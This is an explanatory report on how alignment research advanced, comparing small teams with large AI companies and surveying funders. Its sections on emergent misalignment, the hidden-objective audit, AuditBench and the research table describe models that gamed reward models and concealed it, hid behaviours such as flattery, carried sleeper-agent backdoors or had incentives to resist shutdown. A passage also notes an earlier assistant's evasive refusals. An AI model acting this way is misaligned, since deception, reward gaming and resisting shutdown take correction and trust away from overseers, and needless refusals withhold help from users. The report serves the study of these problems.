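$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum \hat{r}_1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum \hat{r}_1\right) + \exp\left(\sum \hat{r}_2\right)}$$

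If the scores in clip 1 add up to 2 and those in clip 2 add up to 1, the model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the system to get a high predicted score, while people keep comparing new clips.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true score in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and in one game it never learned to beat the first level. The most striking result was a simulated robot that learned to do backflips, a task for which it's unclear how anyone would have written a score by hand. The robot learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

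The experiments were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run took about a day on one graphics processor and cost about $25. The human comparisons for it would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Many university groups could have afforded this, so computing budgets don't explain why the work happened at the companies.

University groups had the basic idea first. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained agents from people's preferences in 2012, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published a closely related method the same year. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge both, and describe their own main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and much more complex behaviour. A team of six therefore scaled up work by teams of three in the paper that the field usually treats as the beginning of RLHF.

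Researchers next applied the method to language. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out learned rewards as a research direction. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train models to continue and summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT.

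The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, nine of them marked as primary, and about 40 contractors supplied the human data. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further) on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to train the language model to earn a higher predicted reward.

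People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement in bias, and the model usually followed harmful instructions.

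The final training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second). That is at least 6,000 times what the processor in the 2017 Atari experiments could have done in a day, but less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3. So RLHF took little extra compute for anyone who already had GPT-3, but only OpenAI did. OpenAI also had a stream of real prompts from its customers, which an outside group would have struggled to replace.

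OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later in 2022, and other developers soon adopted it. Small teams began this line of work and a large organisation scaled it up, but the two companies involved in 2017 were already among the best-funded AI laboratories in the world. Some of the same people also worked on both stages, as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper.

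### Sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network by working out what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

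In 2022, Nelson Elhage and 15 co-authors, mostly at Anthropic, offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few features are active at once. To interpret such a network, researchers have to separate the patterns.

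A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a small network that takes a list of neuron activations, $\mathbf{x}$, and rebuilds it as a sum of features, each with a strength. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction and $\mathbf{c}$ is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. If the theory of superposition is right, the features that survive this pressure should be close to the ones the model uses.

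Three researchers at the start-up Conjecture, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, ran the first test in this line of work and reported it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022. They made artificial data out of known features and found, to their slight surprise, that a very simple autoencoder could recover those features. Their results on a small language model were much less clear, but they published the unfinished work so that others could build on it.

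Other people soon applied sparse autoencoders to real language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. The first paper has five authors, affiliated with EleutherAI (a non-profit that releases open models), MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. Anthropic's has 24 authors but lists only five as core contributors. About the same number of people may have done most of the work on each project, but Anthropic's five had 19 colleagues and a company's infrastructure to draw on.

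The two groups used their resources differently. Cunningham and colleagues studied open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and one of their main experiments used about 7 million activations. Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler, single-layer model but trained on 8 billion activations, and found that more data made the features clearer. They also produced detailed case studies and a public feature browser.

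The smaller paper also had substantial results. The researchers asked GPT-4 to describe each feature from examples, then tested how well the description predicted the feature's activity on new text. Their features scored much better than single neurons or the output of older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last. They could also change the model's answer on a simple grammatical task by editing fewer features than an older method needed.

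This is the clearest case of a small group and a large company making the same advance at the same time, but they didn't work in isolation. The theory came from Anthropic. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic commented on the Conjecture report and later replicated its results on artificial data. Sharkey helped write both the Conjecture report and the small group's paper. The small group also borrowed its scoring method from OpenAI. When both sides publish early, ideas can move between them like this, and asking which side started becomes rather artificial.

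In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling to the public (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and flaws in computer code, and some related to deception and power-seeking. Scaling also brought problems, as about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens (pieces of text).

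This paper has 26 authors, all at Anthropic. One of them is Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the small group's paper, who had since joined the company. Templeton and colleagues did not disclose the model's size, and no outside group could have done the same experiment without access to its internal activations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also made scaling sparse autoencoders one of its two main goals. Eight of its researchers improved the training method, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

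In 2025, two teams raised serious doubts about the usefulness of sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested whether the autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, and the team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a wider set of tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and found that simple alternatives could achieve similar results.

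These two findings aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) separately reports that the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders were about the same on trained models as on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

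Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of sparse autoencoders depends on the task and what you compare them with. In one test of steering a model towards a chosen language, editing the activations directly scored 84.5, while editing them through a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. They caution that the two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. These comparisons also don't test exploring a model when you don't yet know what to look for, a task for which sparse autoencoders may be better suited.

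Sparse autoencoders opened a line of work, but it is still unsettled whether people can use them to read a model's thoughts. A 16-author paper, mostly from Anthropic, supplied the theory at the start, and teams of five and eight produced much of the later criticism. The idea that small teams begin work and large organisations scale it up describes the period in between reasonably well.

### Emergent misalignment

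Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six co-authors reported in early 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it misbehave broadly. Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, led the project, and the team found the effect by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans.

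In a control experiment, the team used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the code itself couldn't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter.

The team could do this without owning the hardware because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service. It also reproduced the effect in open models, though less strongly. Because the clearest result required a frontier model, this is a poor example of a small group working independently of the large companies, though the team needed only the kind of access that any customer could buy.

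A few months later, OpenAI followed up with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which Miles Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. They found several features associated with badly behaved characters, and the one they called a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the misalignment.

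An outside team couldn't have run this analysis on GPT-4o, because the fine-tuning service doesn't show customers the model's activations. The work was also a success for sparse autoencoders soon after DeepMind had turned away from them. The task was exploratory, since the researchers didn't know beforehand which features they were looking for.

Meanwhile, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and three co-authors produced the effect in open models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, which made it much cheaper to study. Arb Research names Turner and Soligo, along with Betley and Wang, among the main people working on the subject. A small team began this line of work. Later progress depended partly on access, the only part that needed a large company, and partly on making the experiment cheap enough for other researchers to run.

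### Author counts for eight other advances

Three cases are too few to say much about team size, so the table adds eight more papers. It covers seven lines of work that the reviews recognise and lists a paper with a strong claim to have started each one. Interpretability has two rows because the study of circuits and the study of superposition began separately.

The two earliest lines of work concern what goals an AI system should have. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to design a system that would let people correct it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated learning a person's goals as a game between the person and a robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned general worries about accidents into problems that machine-learning researchers could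 run experiments on. In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a way to supervise tasks too hard for one person to judge.

The later papers study modern neural networks more directly. Chris Olah and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that people could trace the small circuits inside a network. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research tested safeguards against an untrustworthy model in *AI Control* (2023). In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it.

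| Work | Line of work | Authors | Lead institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* (2015) | Agent foundations | 4 | Non-profit (MIRI) |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Robustness and reward hacking | 6 | Company (Google) |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | Value learning | 4 | University (Berkeley) |
| *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018) | Scalable oversight | 3 | Company (OpenAI) |
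| *Zoom In* (2020) | Interpretability: circuits | 6 | Company (OpenAI) |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | Interpretability: superposition | 16 | Company (Anthropic) |
| *AI Control* (2023) | AI control | 4 | Non-profit (Redwood Research) |
| *Sleeper Agents* (2024) | Model organisms | 39 | Company (Anthropic) |

The median is 5 authors and the range is 3 to 39. The median is fairly robust to the choice of papers. Removing any one row moves it only to 4 or 6, and adding Anthropic's constitutional AI paper, which has 51 authors, would make it 6. The range isn't robust, because adding that paper would extend it to 51.

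Six of the eight papers have six authors or fewer. Five of the eight came from companies, including three of those six. At most, the table suggests that small projects start lines of work, regardless of where the people are employed. It gives little support to the idea that small organisations do.

The two longest author lists come from Anthropic, which often credits a large part of its staff. As with *Towards Monosemanticity*, the group that led the work may have been several times smaller than the list.

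Some authors also appear in more than one row. Amodei is an author of three of the eight papers and of the 2017 RLHF paper, and Olah is an author of three and of both of Anthropic's sparse autoencoder papers. Small teams may be productive, or a few unusually productive people may prefer to work in them. Eight papers are too few to separate these explanations.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

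The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the obvious small group to contrast with these successes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Burden, it originally aimed to build safe advanced AI and later shifted towards studying the dangers. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, hoping that people would understand how an idealised agent should reason before anyone built a powerful AI system.

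The work on corrigibility is an example of this research. Suppose an AI system has an off switch and chooses whatever action has the highest expected value. If its designers set the value it places on being switched off too low, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch, and if they set it too high, it has a reason to make people press it. They could try to make it exactly indifferent, but Burden explains that this can give the system a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome isn't among the best. Soares and colleagues didn't find a satisfactory answer, but they showed that an apparently simple engineering request was hard to meet.

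In 2016 MIRI also published a second agenda that was closer to machine learning, but the main researchers behind it seem to have left before much came of it. MIRI began another, largely unpublished programme in 2017, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that the programme had mostly failed to meet their hopes.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, so the priority should be persuading governments to stop the development of dangerous systems. Its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI did not claim to have solved the problems or shown them to be unimportant.

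Whether the research programme failed depends on how you measure failure. None of it became standard practice the way RLHF did. Ouyang and colleagues cite MIRI's work as an example of the abstract research their own work departs from. Few people still work on the programme, and agent foundations accounts for only about 1% of safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences.

However, other researchers took over many of MIRI's questions. People now test real models for resistance to shutdown, and Arb Research lists it among the symptoms of emergent misalignment. Arb Research also labels each agenda with the "orthodox" problem it tries to solve. One of the most common labels, that value is fragile and hard to specify, comes from a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky. Citation counts and adoption rates would tend to miss this influence, because people rarely cite the source of a question that everyone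 in the field knows.

MIRI was committed to mathematics at a time when the most capable AI systems turned out to be large neural networks that nobody had designed in detail. A much larger institute with the same approach might have had the same problem, so it would also be a mistake to attribute the outcome to MIRI's small size. Large companies end programmes too, as OpenAI did when it disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

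### Why a list of successes cannot give a success rate

The table answers the question "how many breakthroughs came from small teams?" A funder or a researcher would want to know how many small teams produce breakthroughs, which is a different question. The two are related by

$$\frac{P(\text{small} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{large} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{small})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{large})} \times \frac{P(\text{small})}{P(\text{large})}$$

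A list of successes gives you the left-hand side. You want to know the first ratio on the right, and to calculate it you also need the last ratio, which compares how many small and large projects people started.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has started 900 small projects and 100 large ones. If 2% of the small projects and 6% of the large ones succeed, 18 small projects and 6 large ones will have succeeded. Small teams will account for 75% of the successes, the same share as in the table, although a large project is three times as likely to succeed. If the field had instead started equal numbers of each, the same 75% would mean that small projects were three times as likely to succeed.

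Nobody seems to know how often small and large alignment teams succeed, because abandoned projects often leave no paper. This probably affects small and large groups differently. A three-person team that gives up may move on without publishing, while a large company can try several approaches and publish the one that worked. Bricken and colleagues are unusually open about a failed approach, though it is on record only because a related project at the same company succeeded. Before *Towards Monosemanticity*, they spent a lot of time trying to build models without superposition, and concluded that this couldn't work because neurons could still respond to several unrelated things.

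Even with a complete list of projects, reviewers would still recognise a breakthrough partly by what happened afterwards. The 2017 RLHF paper is famous because OpenAI later used the method on GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The academic papers from 2012 contained much of the same idea, but few people outside the subject have heard of them. If no company had wanted a chatbot that followed instructions, the 2017 paper might be almost as obscure, even though the six people who wrote it would have done the same work. Large organisations therefore scale up what small teams begin and also, to some extent, determine which of those teams' work people remember.

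## What can large AI companies do that small groups cannot?

A frontier AI company can offer alignment researchers four things that are hard to get elsewhere: access, computing power, engineers and a product.

Staff at large AI companies can study a model before its release, look at its internal activations, or go back to an earlier stage of its training and train it differently. Most outsiders can only send it text and read the reply, or sometimes pay to fine-tune it. Companies also hold records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside researchers see very little of this information.

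Computing power matters most when a method only works in large models or a problem only appears in them. Engineers are needed to build the training software and keep the hardware running. A product lets a company try a method on millions of people without persuading anyone else to adopt it.

Two Anthropic projects show how much these advantages mattered at the time, and how much open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have since reduced them.

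### Constitutional AI

RLHF usually needs tens of thousands of human judgements. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgements about harm with a model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. The helpful model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. In one example, the original answer recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the rewritten answer advises against doing so. The researchers then fine-tuned another model on the rewritten answers.

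Next, this fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues combined these choices with 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness, so people still supervised helpfulness. The researchers then trained a reward model on the combined data and used reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, were almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial subjects. Crowdworkers also judged the largest models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human judgements of harm. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the people who made the older judgements had probably favoured evasive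 answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than from AI feedback.

A small team came up with the paper's main ideas and tested them, using tools that dozens of colleagues had built. The paper has 51 authors, but its contribution statement names only five under "research". Jared Kaplan came up with the main ideas while talking with Amanda Askell, Saurav Kadavath and Yuntao Bai, and Bai ran most of the experiments. Sandipan Kundu worked on harmlessness scores and generating prompts. Most of the other credits are for training the underlying models, building the reinforcement learning and evaluation software, and running the computing cluster.

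In 2022, a small outside group could have had the same idea, written the principles, and tried out critique and revision by prompting a commercial model. Bai and colleagues thought the supervised stage would be especially accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning. But very few outside groups could have run the second stage on a model with 52 billion parameters. Models got much better at recognising harmful answers as they grew, so a small group that tried the second stage on a much smaller model might have got poor results and dropped a good idea.

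By 2025, one person could do both stages. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated them at Stanford on Llama 3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using about 11,000 revised conversations and 6,000 comparisons. Zhang replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, and the model's helpfulness score fell by 9.8%.

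The model also sometimes ended its answers by repeating friendly sign-offs. Zhang suggests that only larger models can improve themselves in this way. But Zhang tested only one model and traced the repetition to emojis in the training data, which better cleaning might have fixed, so this is weak evidence for a minimum size. Zhang also relied partly on large companies. The prompts and principles came from Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-4o made the comparisons.

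Four researchers from Cambridge, MATS, the Allen Institute for AI and Anthropic have since used the approach to shape a model's overall character (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025, *Open Character Training*). They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including a loving one and a malicious one, and trained each persona into three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A larger open-weight model acted out each persona to provide examples. The newly trained models then wrote about themselves and talked to themselves, producing another 12,000 transcripts for training.

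To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which, then had another model guess the choice from its answers. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after, so different models given the same constitution ended up with similar characters.

A small group can now carry out the whole method on small models. But it can't decide how Claude or ChatGPT will behave, and it can't easily tell how closely its version matches the one the companies use because, as Maiya and colleagues note, the companies haven't published the full details.

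### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a goal that a model was hiding (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

Researchers first taught a model about flaws in the reward models that companies use for RLHF. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other flaws that it had learned about but not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

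Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. This suggests that access helps, but four teams are too few to prove much, and since the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result can't show which mattered.

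Anthropic's size helped because it had its own model to retrain and open to inspection, and it could find enough skilled people to form several teams who didn't know what the model had been trained to hide. At the time, a small group could have trained an open-weight model to hide something, but if all five members had worked on the training, they would already know the secret and couldn't test whether they would have discovered it. Auditors also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

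Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) partly solved both problems in *AuditBench*. They released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Each model is a version of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to have the behaviour and not to confess to it. They replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start each investigation without remembering the last one.

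The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as raw text. Tools that used the model's internals did worse. In one case, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 of 16 with each of two tools that didn't use the model's internals.

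This makes access to a model's internals look less important than it did in the 2025 audit. But the agent may have been bad at using the evidence it got from them. Sheshadri and colleagues found several cases where it had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. The planted behaviours were also narrow, and may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Even the successful tools needed more control over the model than a chat window provides.

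A small group can now download these models and test new auditing methods on them. Making more of them is somewhat harder. Sheshadri and colleagues made half of the 56 using examples written by a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which will act out bad behaviour that the public version might refuse to act out. A small group could probably manage without that version, since Maiya and colleagues got an open-weight model to play a malicious character. But nobody outside a company can audit its unreleased models without its permission.

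### The rise and fall of OpenAI's Superalignment team

Researchers inside a company don't own its models or computers, so they depend on its priorities. The best-documented example is OpenAI's Superalignment team.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

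The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work with large amounts of computing power. To check that this system was aligned, the team would use AI to help people judge difficult work, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them, much as Anthropic later did in its audit.

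*Weak-to-strong generalization*, the team's best-known result, came out in December 2023. To study how people could supervise systems smarter than themselves, as they may one day have to, the team had a weak model supervise a strong one. It trained GPT-4 using a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 and solved some hard problems that its supervisor had got wrong. This was encouraging, but GPT-4 had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and a future system may have no such examples for tasks that no person can do.

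An outside group could have run a similar experiment on smaller open models, but not on GPT-4. OpenAI also offered $10 million for outside work on the same problems through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, but Sutskever never came back to work and formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

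Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received close to 20%. Managers also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra processors between quarterly budgets. Most of the sources said the problems got worse after Altman's return, when the team no longer had Sutskever to argue for it, though one said they had existed from the start.

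Nobody seems to have told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew's summary, a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation found that the team got about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. On the most generous reading, OpenAI may not yet have broken its promise when it closed the team. Researchers negotiating with a company would do better to ask for a specific number of processors by a specific date.

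Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division so they would not be isolated. That could be a sensible reason, because a separate team may have little influence on the models a company releases. But it doesn't explain why the team had so little computing power while it existed.

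Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI and left over the following months, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. However, Leike made similar complaints publicly, and departing employees had a strong financial reason to stay quiet because OpenAI had required them to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause, that he had not known about it, and that the company was changing it.

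### What company safety research covers

People noticed when Superalignment lost its resources, but a company can also influence research more gradually, through what it asks its staff to study and what it lets them publish.

Strauss and colleagues looked for this influence in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies (about 15% of their papers) and 795 from the universities (about 12%).

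The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while only universities still did research on ethics and bias. Just 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are used, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial advice, or made-up answers. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise the harm its products do.

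The universities' share was only 6%, though, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem may be that academics can't study how people use a model without the company's records. Alignment itself was one of the two areas the companies favoured. The study may still miss neglected topics within alignment, because it counts a lot of ordinary work on making models follow instructions as alignment.

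Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. This may be because their work is better, but they are also famous and study models that many other researchers use. The study could count only published papers, and Strauss and colleagues say that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. If the most commercially sensitive results are the least likely to be published, the papers will make company research look more like academic research than it is.

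### Should safety researchers work inside the companies?

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers at the leading companies did a great deal to advance AI capabilities. He says early work on RLHF for language models barely differed from what someone trying only to make AI more capable would have done. Another example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Schulman presented it as alignment work because a model that could look things up might be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into AI development.

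Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, disputes how much it mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo replies that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, and says the larger model had already been fine-tuned on good answers. But Ouyang and colleagues' main comparison was with the original GPT-3, so it doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from the effect of the example answers.

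Ngo's argument depends only partly on this dispute. It is also about how easily people can justify work they already want to do. Almost any improvement to a model can be useful for safety in some scenario, so a researcher under pressure to help with a product can usually find such a scenario. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but thinks people whose work tends to have the opposite of its intended effect shouldn't have great power.

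In October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to resign from frontier AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. Bengio suggests working at places such as LawZero, a non-profit he founded, to which the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. LawZero is a real alternative, but Bengio is also recruiting for his own organization.

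People can agree that competition between AI companies is dangerous and still disagree about whether to leave one. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to the evaluation non-profit METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a similar warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff who were still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

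The case for staying at a large AI company is mostly about access. Bengio concedes that company researchers have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, made an early version of this argument in 2019, in a remark that Ngo quotes. He wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, and believed that alignment research needed one. Altman and Brockman made a similar point in 2024 when they called for "a very tight feedback loop" between safety research and the models under development. Both statements also justify building more powerful models, which is what worries Ngo.

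Leike had good reason to be disillusioned, which makes the example more persuasive. Popular Science quotes Leike as having joined OpenAI because it seemed "the best place in the world to do this research". After the disagreement over priorities, Leike moved to Anthropic, another frontier company, rather than to a university or non-profit.

Part of the disagreement is about where researchers can do the best alignment work. The experiments with open-weight models suggest that researchers outside the large companies can now do much more of this work than they could in 2022, though often a year or two after a company did it first. That delay may be acceptable when developing a general method, but not when looking for a dangerous flaw in a model that a company plans to release next month.

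The other question is whether a safety researcher's presence helps the company to race, by improving its products or making it look more responsible. If it does, even excellent research might not outweigh that harm. This can't be judged from citation counts or the quality of a paper, because it depends on what the company would have done without the researcher. Leaving the company doesn't end a researcher's dependence on AI companies, since an independent evaluator such as METR generally needs a company's cooperation to examine a model before its release.

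## Who pays for alignment research, and does the money steer it?

Alignment researchers outside the large AI companies usually get their funding from philanthropists, governments or investors. The largest source is Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of married couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Only part of the total goes to technical research, which received $46 million in 2024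 and $157 million in 2025, according to Alexander Berger in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, has best guesses for the other philanthropic funders. These are the larger ones, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
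| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

The 2026 column is rough. The estimate for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is twice its total for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million is a guess at the share for AI safety.

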